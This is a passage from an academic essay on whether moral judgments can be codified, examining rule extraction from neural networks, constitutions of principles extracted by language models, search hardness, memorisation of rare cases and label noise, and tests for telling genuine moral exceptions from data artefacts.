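Clifford and colleagues chose thirty principles after plotting the majority vote's accuracy against the size of the constitution. With the refined principles, accuracy improved only marginally beyond 20 to 30 principles. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy fell above that range. Below that range, the curves for some models and data sets were noisy. The refined principles did better than the original ones at every size.

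A true fidelity–complexity curve can't go down as rules are added, because it shows the best score possible with each number of rules, and an extra rule can always be ignored. This curve falls because every applicable principle gets an equal vote, so the weaker principles added late can outvote the better ones. The plateau, in the mid-sixties on average, may be due as much to inconsistent annotators as to missing rules.

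Counting the refined principles also understates their complexity. A language model refines a principle by rewriting it based on cases where the principle succeeded and cases where it failed, and the result is often a rule with an exception built in. One refined principle is to prefer concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Another is to prefer complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Each counts as one principle, just as each of TREPAN's long questions counted as one question. The second also leaves most of the problem unsolved, because the reader still has to decide how much detail is excessive.

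### How much the reader supplies

The reader's contribution is clearest in one of the eighteen combinations of model and data set. DeepSeek v3.1 extracted thirty original principles from AlpacaEval, and at least half of them applied to none of the 128 test pairs. With this list, the majority vote scored 61.7% and the judge scored 68.0%. GPT-4o had reproduced 72.6% of the choices in Findeis and colleagues' AlpacaEval sample with no principles, while in Clifford and colleagues' experiments it scored 64.1% with thirty original principles and 68.0% with thirty refined ones. The test pairs were different, so small gaps mean little, but there is no sign that the list helped GPT-4o predict these choices.

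Even with majority voting, a language model still has to decide which answer each principle favours. When two different models both thought that one of the original principles applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Refinement raised this to 73%. A single model applying the same principles twice agreed with itself about 80% of the time. So some of the disagreement comes from models being inconsistent, and the rest from different models reading the same sentence differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar problem with rules that people wrote. Five models applied the 56 rules of a constitution, and for many of the rules at least one model disagreed with the others in some of the test scenarios.

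The models also discover different principles. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini extracted lists from PRISM, a data set that includes conversations about contentious topics, and the lists scored 65.7% and 66.0% with their own judges. DeepSeek's first ten principles include showing understanding of the user's concern and attending to personal relationships. GPT-4o-mini's include inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. Two lists can thus predict the same choices almost equally well while giving different accounts of what people care about. Findeis and colleagues likewise note that their own constitutions may reproduce an annotator's choices without capturing the annotator's reasons.

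McDowell would have expected some of this. He thought that following a rule depends on a shared sense of how to continue, and language models acquire something like that sense from human writing. A short constitution may match a person's choices because its reader has already learned most of what that person knows, which leaves open whether the list on its own is a codification. To find out how much the principles contribute, a researcher can plot the same curve for several readers, starting each curve at that reader's score with no principles. It also helps to include choices that go against the reader's preferences irregularly, as the cats, colours and ice creams did, so that the reader can't match them by following its preferences or by always reversing them.

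## Can a compact rule exist and escape extraction?

A narrow rule language can make a short code look long, and a search can miss a short rule that its language can express. In both cases, the curve has a long tail or stays flat even though a compact code exists. The opposite error can occur when a language model reads the rules, because the model fills in what the list leaves out and the list can then look shorter than the code behind it.

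### One rule or several hundred

Suppose a network excuses a broken promise whenever at least six of eleven mitigating facts hold. In a language that can count, this is one rule. A language limited to an or-of-ands must instead list conjunctions, such as "facts 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 all hold", any one of which is enough to excuse the broken promise. If exactly six facts hold, the conjunction that covers the case must include all six, because one that left out a fact would also excuse a case with only five. The list therefore needs 462 conjunctions, one for each possible set of six facts.

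The rule "an odd number of these ten conditions hold", which computer scientists call parity, is even harder to write this way. Changing any one condition reverses the verdict, so each conjunction has to specify all ten and covers one of the 1,024 possible cases. An odd number of conditions hold in half of those cases, so the rule needs 512 conjunctions. A decision tree has to test all ten conditions on every path, so it needs 1,024 leaves, the endpoints where a verdict is assigned.

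| Rule | Rules if the language can count | Conjunctions | Leaves of the smallest tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 11 | 1 | 462 | 924 |
| At least 11 of 21 | 1 | 352,716 | 705,432 |
| An odd number of 10 | 1 | 512 | 1,024 |
| An odd number of 20 | 1 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |

If all cases are equally common, the parity rule's curve for conjunctions starts at 50% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each added conjunction, so it looks like the curve for a pure list of exceptions. A decision tree that stops one question short on every path contains 511 questions and still scores 50%.

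The choice matters much less between general-purpose programming languages, where the shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that this is because someone can write a translator from one language to the other. An or-of-ands can't express a general translator, so the gap here has no fixed limit and grows rapidly with the number of conditions.

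Measures of complexity can have the same bias. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, search for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". They score such a rule by the length it would have as an or-of-ands, which is M times the number of ways to choose M conditions from N, then take the logarithm and divide it by the highest value possible for the available inputs. With eleven inputs, "at least six of eleven" has a length of 6 × 462 = 2,772 and gets the maximum score of 1, while "all eleven" has a length of 11 and scores 0.30. Most people would find the two rules about equally easy to understand, so a curve drawn with this measure would exaggerate how complicated a threshold rule is.

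### Conditions that tell us nothing on their own

A search can miss a short rule even when the language can express it. Most tree programs are greedy, meaning that they choose the test that helps most at each step and never reconsider it. In the earlier example, a chatbot's refusal is a fault when the question is harmless and a merit when it is dangerous. Suppose half the questions are dangerous and the chatbot refuses half of each kind. People then approve of half the refusals and half the answers, and of half the responses to each kind of question. Knowing only whether the question is dangerous, or only whether the chatbot refused, predicts approval no better than a coin toss, but knowing both predicts it perfectly.

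A tree with four leaves expresses this rule. But the standard greedy programs may build a tree whose size is exponential in the number of features before they do any better than guessing, as Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) explain in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*. When all combinations of features are equally common, these programs choose the feature that correlates most strongly with the verdict. Here every correlation is zero, apart from sampling noise, so the choice is effectively random.

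Suppose there are 50 yes-or-no features and 1,000 cases. After seven questions, only about eight cases remain on each path. If the program has been choosing questions at random, about 74% of the paths will include neither of the two features that matter. Once a path includes one of them, the other becomes a perfect predictor, but the program has no reason to choose either one first. A greedy search can therefore miss a short principle when reasons are holistic.

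Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) proved in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* that when a rule contains an interaction of this kind, the widely used tree program CART needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. A tree chosen by comparing all possible trees needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. CART's difficulty decreases gradually as the balance becomes less exact. In their example, if a feature CART has to find has a small separate effect of size α, CART needs at least on the order of 1/α² examples, or roughly 10,000 when α is 0.01. Real data are rarely balanced exactly, so a greedy search can often detect a small separate effect if the sample is large.

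A neural network can learn rules that CART misses. Tan and colleagues cite a result that an ordinary two-layer network can learn a two-feature interaction from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features. A variant of ordinary training can learn the parity of *k* conditions among *d* features from about *d*^(*k*−1) examples. With 50 features, that is about 50 examples for two conditions but two quadrillion for ten, ignoring constants. So a trained network could easily contain the rule about refusals, and a greedy tree fitted to its verdicts could miss it. Training is much less likely to produce the ten-condition parity rule, which is more useful as an illustration than as a candidate moral code.

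Blanc and colleagues fix the greedy search by scoring small groups of features instead of single ones. The pair "refused" and "dangerous" would then stand out at once. With 50 features there are only 1,225 pairs to score but about 10 billion groups of ten, so the method works only for interactions among a few features.

Someone extracting rules from a network, unlike someone with only a table of labels, can also take one case, change one feature at a time and see whether the network's verdict changes. For the rule about refusals, 51 queries would show that exactly two of the 50 features matter. This is harder with written stories, where changing one fact often means changing others to keep the story coherent.

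Parity-like rules may be rare in real data, so *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) also looks at monotone rules, in which making another condition true can never turn a yes into a no. The threshold rule for broken promises is monotone. The paper proves that greedy programs have limits even on monotone rules, although it describes the evidence as theoretical.

### New features, new curve

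Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, kept the model the same and changed the features that the extracted rules could use. They trained models on nine data sets, for tasks such as predicting someone's gender from the Facebook pages they had liked or a photo's popularity on Flickr from records of behaviour on the site. The data sets had between 1,682 and 190,991 features, nearly all of them absent in any one case. They then used CART to extract trees with at most 32 leaves. In one version the trees could use only the original features, and in the other they used "metafeatures", groups of features that a program had combined because they tended to occur together.

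Metafeatures gave higher fidelity than the original features on eight of the nine data sets, by an average of 6.05 percentage points over all nine. The largest gain was on Flickr, where fidelity rose from 63.2% to 83.7%. The model there labelled about 37% of photos popular, so a rule that called every photo unpopular would have scored about 63%. The trees extracted with the original features were hardly better than that rule. Someone who saw only their curve could have concluded that the model followed no compact rule, although a small tree using metafeatures removed more than half of the disagreement with the model. For most data sets, the advantage of metafeatures held at every tree depth from one to five.

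Categories that make sense to people did not always help. For one set of film-viewing data, Ramon and colleagues also tried 18 categories made by experts. Fidelity was 71.5% with these categories, 75.5% with the individual films and 78.9% with the automatic groups. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 72%. So a researcher who describes moral cases in a philosopher's preferred categories could do worse than one who uses the raw details.

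The rule count leaves out the information needed to define the new features. For Flickr, the program sorted 190,991 features into 30 groups. Recording each feature's group takes about 937,000 bits, as many as more than 15,000 of the 60-bit rules in the earlier compression example. The groups may still be useful if people can recognise and name them. If nobody can, the short tree depends on a very long list of group assignments.

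### Why no search is guaranteed to succeed

Searching directly for the smallest tree could avoid the mistakes of greedy methods, but Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved that this search is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. They mention that their result covers turning an inscrutable model into a readable tree. It holds even if the researcher can query the model freely, knows its exact definition and will accept a small fixed rate of error.

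The proof starts from another hard problem, placing guards in as few towns on a map as possible so that every road has a guard at one end. Koch and colleagues turn any such map into a function that takes a list of towns and returns yes or no. In its simplest form, the function returns yes when the list contains exactly two towns and a road joins them. They then build a larger version whose smallest tree is small if a few guards are enough and large if many are needed. A program that could quickly find the smallest tree would therefore also solve the guard problem.

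*Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the hardness result to searches that may return a tree any constant number of times larger than the smallest one. Both results concern the worst case, and a network trained on moral verdicts may be far from it. Koch and colleagues also point to a much faster method that works when all combinations of features are equally common. Hardness results explain why no method has a general guarantee, but not how often a particular method fails.

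Cryptography provides short rules that, as far as anyone knows, cannot feasibly be recovered from their outputs. A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key. It always gives the same output for the same input, but without the key, no efficient method can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses, even if it can choose the inputs. Suppose a machine encrypts the description of each case with a 128-bit key and calls the act wrong if the first bit of the result is 1. The whole program fits on a few pages, but anyone who could predict its verdicts on new cases noticeably better than chance, without the key, would have broken the cipher. No efficient extraction method would therefore produce a fidelity–complexity curve that rises noticeably above 50% on new cases.

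That security rests on assumptions that cryptographers widely accept but haven't proved. It also prevents a network from learning the rule through training, because training is itself an efficient method of learning from examples. A network that predicts people's verdicts on new cases must therefore have learned some pattern that isn't hidden in this way. The example shows that a flat curve can't rule out a short code, but it probably doesn't explain why rules extracted from an accurate moral network fall short.

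### Proving that no shorter rule exists

A researcher who has found a fairly long code might want to prove that no shorter one exists. If the code may be any computer program, there is no general way to do this. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that the length of the shortest program can be approached only from above. One could run all possible programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and record the shortest one so far that has printed the list of verdicts and stopped. But some shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will eventually print the list and stop.

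A theorem by Gregory Chaitin limits how far mathematical proof can get round this problem. Suppose a reliable system of axioms could prove, for some particular list of verdicts, that no program shorter than a million bits prints it. A simple program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes a statement of this form, and print the list in question. That program needs to contain only the axioms, the rules of proof and the number one million, which takes far less than a million bits. The proved statement would therefore be false, which contradicts the assumption that the system is reliable. So for every reliable system there is some length such that the system can't prove that any particular list needs a program longer than that. Nearly all sufficiently long lists do need a longer program, because there are far more such lists than programs up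 to that length.

Restricted languages are different because they contain only finitely many rule sets of a given size, and a program can evaluate every one. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 12,960 trees that test one feature and then one more on each branch. If a program checks them all and the best matches a network on 84% of a batch of cases, that proves no tree of this shape does better on that batch.

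There are too many larger trees to check one by one, but the best way to finish a branch depends only on the cases that reach it. A program can therefore solve each branch once and reuse the answer, a technique called dynamic programming. Along any branch, each feature is known to be true, known to be false or not yet asked about, so ten features allow 3^10 = 59,049 branches. Twenty allow about 3.5 billion, and forty about 12 quintillion. Koch and colleagues note that the method's running time grows exponentially with the number of features. Exact search can prove that a small tree is absent when cases have a dozen well-chosen features, but not when they have hundreds.

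Such a proof applies only to the rule language that was searched. For the parity rule, an exact search would correctly show that no tree with fewer than 1,024 leaves reproduces every verdict, even though the rule can be stated in one line.

Finding a compact rule set is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one. If a short rule set matches the network on new cases, a compact code for those verdicts exists, however the rules were found, provided the test cases represent the ones we care about and the complexity isn't hidden in the features. A failed greedy search shows only that one method found nothing in one rule language. A failed exact search shows that the language contains no matching rule set of that size, but there could still be one in another language.

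### Planting rules to find out how often a method misses

A failed search can count as evidence if we know how often the method fails when there is a rule to find. The earlier calculation used an assumed rate of 30% for how often a compact code would produce a long tail. Researchers can measure this rate by planting rules, as Findeis and colleagues did with cats, colours and ice creams. To test extraction from a network, they would label real case descriptions using their own code and train the network until it follows that code. The method's miss rate is the share of planted codes it fails to recover.

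In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on 62 simple tasks with known algorithms, such as adding two binary numbers. They kept only tasks on which a network had reached 100% accuracy, so any failure came from the extraction. Their method examines the internal state of a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and updates that state after each. For binary addition, the internal states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the output digit and the digit to carry. The method turns such clusters into a table of what follows what, then searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table and writes it as computer code.

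It recovered 32 of the 62 algorithms, a miss rate of 48%. Michaud and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, to write a program for each task from examples. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, including 11 that the other method had missed. Together the two approaches missed 19 tasks, or 31%. If we use a miss rate of 48% instead of 30% in the earlier calculation, a long tail lowers the probability of a compact code from 0.33 to 0.21 instead of 0.14. With 31%, the result is almost the same as with 30%.

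These rates don't transfer directly to moral verdicts, because the tasks involved only whole numbers and binary digits, without noise. A useful test for a moral network would use the same case descriptions, the same kind of network and about as many labelling mistakes. The planted codes should vary in length and form, and some should include thresholds and interactions like the one between refusals and danger. The test also needs enough planted codes to estimate the miss rate well. If a method misses 6 of 20, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. If it misses 30 of 100, the range is about 21% to 40%.

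Planting codes also helps researchers interpret positive results. They can label cases using a short code plus thousands of arbitrary exceptions, then check whether the curve levels off in the right place. But researchers can plant only codes they can think of, so a low miss rate on planted codes is weak evidence that the method would find a moral code of a kind nobody has imagined.

### Does it help to look inside the network?

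A rule that takes many terms to describe from the outside can have a short description inside the network, because the network may calculate its verdict in steps. A recurrent network could follow the parity rule with two internal states, "odd so far" and "even so far". Each new condition either switches the state or leaves it alone, and a table with four rows can describe this. Describing the same network from the outside would take 512 conjunctions.

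Odense and d'Avila Garcez looked for short rules of this kind inside networks that recognise images. They described each unit in terms of the units in the layer before it and varied the penalty for complexity to trace a curve. The final layer often had compact rules. On handwritten digits, a small penalty reduced the average complexity score of that layer's rules from 0.7 to 0.06, while the rules' agreement with the network fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%. For the hidden layers, they often found no rules that were both simple and accurate.

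They leave open whether the method or the network is responsible. To save time, their program considers only rules built from the inputs with the largest weights. This shortcut is guaranteed to find the best rule only if every combination of inputs can occur. On small networks, they compared the program with CORELS, an exact search over lists of rules. CORELS was about one to three percentage points better at similar complexity, so the shortcut made little difference there. But CORELS ran out of memory on a network with only 25 hidden units, and no exact search was feasible for the image networks.

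The models that now judge moral cases are much larger. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined 14 language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. To find which attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) affect moral verdicts, they used pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". They gave a model the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how much the verdict changed.

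In each model, the researchers picked ten heads that had stood out on an initial set of moral pairs and tested them on 227 new pairs, some about morality and others about prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. So the models seem to judge theft, rudeness and carelessness largely with the same components, and they don't appear to have a separate moral module from which a researcher could read the code.

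The heads do matter for moral verdicts. Liga and colleagues also used 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of everyday acts labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Removing the ten heads took away 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' scores for the two groups, while removing ten random heads took away 1% to 3%. This locates part of the process but doesn't provide a rule. More than 60% of the difference remained, and Liga and colleagues acknowledge they can't currently tell exactly what a head computes.

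A network can contain information that has little influence on its verdicts. Using the output of the ten heads, a simple classifier was 83% accurate at identifying which of the five kinds of norm a phrase involved, compared with 20% by chance. Yet in seven of the eight models tested for this, interfering with the signal for "moral" weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11%. A rule extracted from information readable inside a network might therefore include facts that hardly affect the network's verdicts.

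The vocabulary problem also arises inside the network. Researchers often describe a model's internal state with features from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of small network that Movva and colleagues used on pairs of answers. Liga and colleagues tested how well 14 sets of such features captured the change in internal state between the two phrases in a pair. Without the word "morally", the features captured between 10% and 49% of the change. With the word, 13 of the 14 sets did worse on average than assuming no change. Rules written in those features could not express most of what separates comforting a child from mocking one.

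## Can the exceptions come from the data or the network instead of morality?

Suppose the search recovers planted codes, the rule language seems rich enough, and the curve still has a long tail. Then the network's judgments really do contain many exceptions. The network may have learned them from people who judge that way, but careless labels, rare training cases, disagreement between raters and an unusual choice of cases can also produce a long tail.

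### Mistaken labels

Suppose 200 of 10,000 training labels are mistakes, such as a rater pressing the wrong key. Feldman and Zhang (2020) note in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that standard training typically reaches 95% to 100% accuracy on the training data, and usually fits even obvious outliers and mislabelled examples. Rules that match a network that has learned these mistakes may need up to 200 extra entries on its training cases, each correcting one case. A researcher can avoid most of these entries by measuring fidelity on cases that neither the rule search nor the network has seen.

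Fitting wrong labels can still disturb the verdicts on new cases. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. In the hardest condition, they replaced 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones, and the networks became much less accurate on new sums. Yet the weights of the hidden units contained regular waves, which a network of this kind can use to add. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit, the answers became nearly perfect. The networks had learned the rule, but the memorised mistakes masked it, and a search that looked only at outputs could easily have missed it. Liu and Lu knew which pattern to keep because the mathematics of addition is well understood, whereas nobody knows what pattern a moral rule would leave. A more general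 method, which sorts the units into one group for the rule and another for the mistakes, helped less.

Decision trees can turn labeling errors into rules. In *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, Weiss and Hirsh (1998) trained trees on 200 chess endgame positions, some mislabeled, to classify whether the game was won. With 10% of labels wrong, small rules (those that correctly classified at most 100 test positions) covered three times as many positions as with clean labels. Preventing the program from making rules for fewer than 20 cases improved accuracy with noisy labels but not with clean ones. So one quick check is to delete the smallest rules and see whether the rest agree better or worse with human labels on new cases.

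Small rules can still be right most of the time, though. In *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, Weiss examined a tree that predicts the party of members of Congress from their votes. Of its 50 rules, 45 correctly classified fewer than ten training cases each. On new cases, these 45 made most of the tree's errors, but they were wrong only about 25% of the time, compared with about 2% for the five larger rules.

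A researcher can also look for individual mistakes in the data. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) ranks training examples by how much each one adds to a measure of the network's complexity. In data where people had mislabelled 39.7% of the examples, mislabelled ones made up 94.4% of the top 100. The correct labels were known in that experiment, but the ranking doesn't show whether an unusual moral verdict is a mistake or a sincere exception.

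Stopping training early, before the network has memorised much, is a common but unreliable remedy. Liu and Lu found that their networks at first fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), stopping at the peak of a complexity measure worked when few labels were wrong but failed when many were.

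Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to remove. If hurried raters misread double negatives, a network can learn to reverse its verdict whenever a description contains one, and it will do the same on new cases. *Small Disjuncts*, a research summary, describes this problem in work by Danyluk and Provost on diagnosing telephone faults. Errors in their data were often systematic, and they found it hard to tell noise from true exceptions.

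### Rare cases that a network has to memorise

One might hope to train a network that learns the general pattern and ignores one-off cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that such a network would often be less accurate. He defined the memorisation of a training case as a difference between two probabilities:

memorisation = P(network gives the case its label, if trained with it) − P(network gives the case that label, if trained without it)

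A score near 1 means that the network gets the case right only because it has seen it.

To apply the argument to moral verdicts, suppose that 50,000 judged acts fall into many kinds of situation, and that a network can't predict the verdict for a kind until it has seen an example. Some kinds appear only once, such as a promise to someone who has since lost their memory. Memorising that example will help with future cases if the kind makes up about 1 in 50,000 cases, but will hardly help if it makes up 1 in 50 million. The network can't distinguish these possibilities from one example, so it has to memorise the useless examples as well to get the useful ones right.

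Feldman proved that each one-off case the network fails to fit adds a fixed amount, τ, to its expected error:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind of situation, n is the number of training cases, and E is the average over all kinds. The chance that a kind appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once. Feldman worked out an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training cases, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In this example, about 17% of the training cases are the only case of their kind. With yes-or-no labels, a learner that guesses on kinds that appeared only once is wrong on 12.5% of new cases, compared with 8.5% for the best possible learner.

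The argument also holds for noisy labels, as long as the label on a one-off case is more likely to be right than any other label. When a labelling error occurs in a common kind of situation, the other examples show what the label should have been, and memorising the error can do harm. A network tuned for accuracy will therefore tend to have a tail that mixes real exceptions with labelling errors, and counting the cases behind each rule won't distinguish them.

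Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on photographs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, giving each network a random 70% of the training images so they could compare networks trained on an image with networks trained without it. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6.

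They also looked for pairs in which memorising one training image helped with one test image, and found 1,641 in ImageNet. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, they found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images. Training without the memorised images in these pairs reduced accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% overall, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 test images. Those 888 images account for nearly all of the overall loss, so the benefit of memorising was mostly confined to a few close matches. The strongest pairs were usually near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which exaggerates the effect, but more than 80% of the pairs were weaker than these, and most of those were images that merely looked alike.

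Later work suggests that whether memorisation helps a network depends on the data. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image an arbitrary extra label and added a second output to the network to predict it. Because the extra labels were unrelated to the images, the network could learn them only by memorising. On ImageNet, the second output was right about 70% of the time by the end of training. Becker and colleagues then penalised the network for making these predictions possible. Accuracy on new images rose by 1.5 points on the full ImageNet data, and substantially when they had added wrong labels. It did not improve on smaller portions of ImageNet, and it fell on CIFAR-100. They suggest that memorising helps when there are too few examples to show the real pattern. Moral data sets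 are often both small and noisy, so it is hard to predict whether memorising would help or hurt.

Networks can also combine cases they have memorised. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up the values of three images, including some that appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each image separately and memorised the rare ones could handle two rare images together, even though they had never seen that combination. A moral network that had memorised twenty unusual considerations from one case each might likewise judge all 190 pairs of them. A list of if–then rules could then need an entry for many of those pairs, which would make its tail of exceptions far longer than the list of considerations the network had learned.

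### Checking whether an exception is real

The most direct test for random slips is to train new networks on fresh samples of cases, judged by different people, and see which exceptions recur. Suppose a kind of situation makes up 1 in 10,000 cases and each sample contains 10,000 cases. About 63% of samples will then include at least one. If a network can learn an exception from one example, a real exception has a 63% chance of recurring in each new network. If raters make random slips on 2% of cases, a slip has at most about a 2% chance of recurring. With five new networks, a real exception would recur at least twice about 94% of the time, and a slip less than 1% of the time.

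Retraining on random subsets of the old data, as Feldman and Zhang did, is cheaper but less informative here. It identifies verdicts that depend on a single training case, but these include both slips and rare exceptions, so it doesn't separate the two.

Systematic errors will pass the retraining test if the new raters make them too. To catch these errors, a researcher can collect careful verdicts on the exceptional cases from new people. After fifty rules, network B from the broken-promise example still disagreed with its rules on 58 cases in a thousand. For each of these, the researcher could write a new case of the same kind, reword anything confusing and ask 20 people for a verdict. The case would pass if at least 15 of them agreed with the network. If people were evenly split, each case would pass by luck about 2% of the time, or about one case in the 58, so it is worth running a second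 round for those that pass. Raters should also see ordinary cases, or they may guess that the researcher is looking for exceptions. Agrawal and colleagues ran a small version of this test in their preregistered experiments on the Moral Machine.

### Simple judges with a complicated majority

A group's judgments can contain an exception that no member makes, even when the exception is stable and careful raters confirm it as a group. Suppose Ann condemns any act that harms someone, Ben any act that involves a lie, and Carla any act that breaks a promise. Each follows a rule with one condition. The majority condemns an act when at least two of the conditions hold, so describing its verdicts takes three rules with two conditions each: harm and a lie, harm and a broken promise, or a lie and a broken promise.

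If all eight combinations of the conditions are equally common, the best if–then rules give these curves:

| Rule count | Fidelity to a network trained on one rater | Fidelity to a network trained on the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

If eleven people each follow a different condition, their majority judgment follows a six-of-eleven rule like the one in the previous section. Writing that rule takes 462 conjunctions unless the rule language can count.

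A different version of the problem arises when each case gets a single label from a randomly chosen rater. Ann, Ben and Carla agree on two of the eight combinations and split two to one on the other six. Even a model that always predicts the majority verdict would match only 75% of the labels. A researcher might attribute the other 25% to carelessness, although all three raters apply their rules perfectly.

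Drawing a separate curve for each rater would show whether the exceptions come from combining people's verdicts. This takes many verdicts per person, because someone who judges 100 cases will on average meet an exception that affects 1% of cases only once. Having few verdicts can also make anyone's judgment look simple, so for a fair comparison the pooled curve should use the same number of verdicts as each individual curve. If the individual curves level off early and the pooled one doesn't, much of the tail comes from combining people. Cousins and colleagues' compact models of individual choices about kidney patients are consistent with this, but their cases were very simple.

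### A test set full of unusual cases

Fidelity depends on the mix of test cases, as in the crate of tomatoes example, and an unusual mix can lengthen the curve's tail. Suppose a network follows one main rule and fifty exceptions. In everyday life, the main rule settles 95% of cases and each exception settles 0.1%. A philosopher who finds the exceptions interesting builds a test set in which the main rule settles 50% of cases and each exception settles 1%. Reaching 95% fidelity takes one rule on everyday cases and 46 on the philosopher's test set.

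The researcher can correct for this by weighting each test case by its kind's share of everyday life divided by that kind's share of the test set. Cases under the main rule get a weight of 95/50, or 1.9, and exceptional cases get 0.1/1, or 0.1. The main rule's fidelity then rises from 50% to 95%, which matches its share of everyday life. Estimating how often people face each kind of situation would take a separate survey.

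Collecting too many unusual cases and weighting them down is better than collecting too few and weighting them up. By a standard formula, 1,000 of the philosopher's cases, reweighted to match everyday life, are about as informative as 550 everyday cases. But 1,000 everyday cases, reweighted to match the philosopher's set, are about as informative as 190 of the philosopher's cases, because the 50 exceptional cases among them have to represent half the total.

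Reweighting changes how fast the curve rises, but an exact list needs 51 rules either way. Reweighting can therefore show that exceptions rarely matter in practice, but it is no evidence that they are unreal.

### Results that would count for real exceptions

The tests predict different results for different sources of an exception:

| Source | Networks trained on fresh samples | New, careful raters | Curves for single raters |
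|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | rarely repeat it | reject it | do not show it |
| Systematic labelling error | repeat it if the new raters make the same error | reject it | may show it |
| Pooling | repeat it | accept it by majority | do not show it |
| Real exception | repeat it if their data include such a case | accept it | show it |

An exception that matches the entire last row is good evidence about how people judge. One such exception is only weak evidence for the uncodifiability thesis, because a code can include it. A better test of the thesis is how the number of confirmed exceptions grows as researchers collect more cases.

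Doubling the data doubles the number of random slips. *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997) found this kind of growth in experiments with 19 data sets and five pruning methods, where more training data often made the trees proportionally larger without making them significantly more accurate. Real exceptions would increase more slowly. On the three invented lists from earlier, doubling a large set of cases would reveal about one more rule if the shares halve, about 41% more if they shrink like 1/i², and about 59% more if they shrink like 1/i^1.5. If confirmed exceptions kept increasing at either of the faster rates, that would be the best support these tests could give McDowell. If new ones nearly stopped appearing, a compact code would be more likely.

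### Exceptions that the network never learned

Conversely, a curve may level off early only because the training data lacked people's rarer exceptions, so an early plateau doesn't by itself show that people follow a compact code.

Suppose people's judgments follow the slowest of the invented lists, an endless one with shares proportional to 1/i^1.5. A set of 10,000 training verdicts would include cases under about 650 of the rules, about 440 of them only once. A network that learned all 650 would still get about 4.4% of new cases wrong, assuming it misjudges every case under a rule absent from its training data. A network that ignored one-off cases would learn only about 220 rules and get about 5.8% wrong. A hundred rules would then have about 98% fidelity to this second network but would agree with people on only about 92% of cases. The curve would be close to its plateau even though people's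 exceptions never end.

Methods that limit memorisation, such as penalising complexity or compressing a network, do most harm to groups with few examples. Feldman compared two groups that each contained 5,000 kinds of situation. Limiting memorisation raised the error rate by about 1.5 percentage points in the group with 50,000 training cases and about 3.5 points in the group with 10,000. When Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation on a version of ImageNet in which some classes had few images, the network could no longer recognise those classes. A network trained on moral judgments with the same limits might lose the exceptions that matter mainly to people in unusual circumstances, such as refugees or carers.

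Fidelity can't reveal the loss, because the rules and the network make the same mistake. Two warning signs are a large gap between the network's accuracy and the ceiling, and a large number of one-off cases in the training data. In the example, about 440 of the 10,000 training cases (4.4%) are the only case under their rule, which matches the share of new cases that fall under rules with no training cases. Statisticians call using the first share to estimate the second the Good–Turing estimate. To use it, someone has to decide which cases belong to the same kind.

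Researchers can also test the extracted rules with invented counterexamples, as philosophers do. They can show people the rules, ask for cases where the rules go wrong, and give those cases to the network and to other raters. If the network gives the same verdict as the rules but the raters reject it, people make an exception that the network never learned, and no method of extracting rules from that network could have found it.

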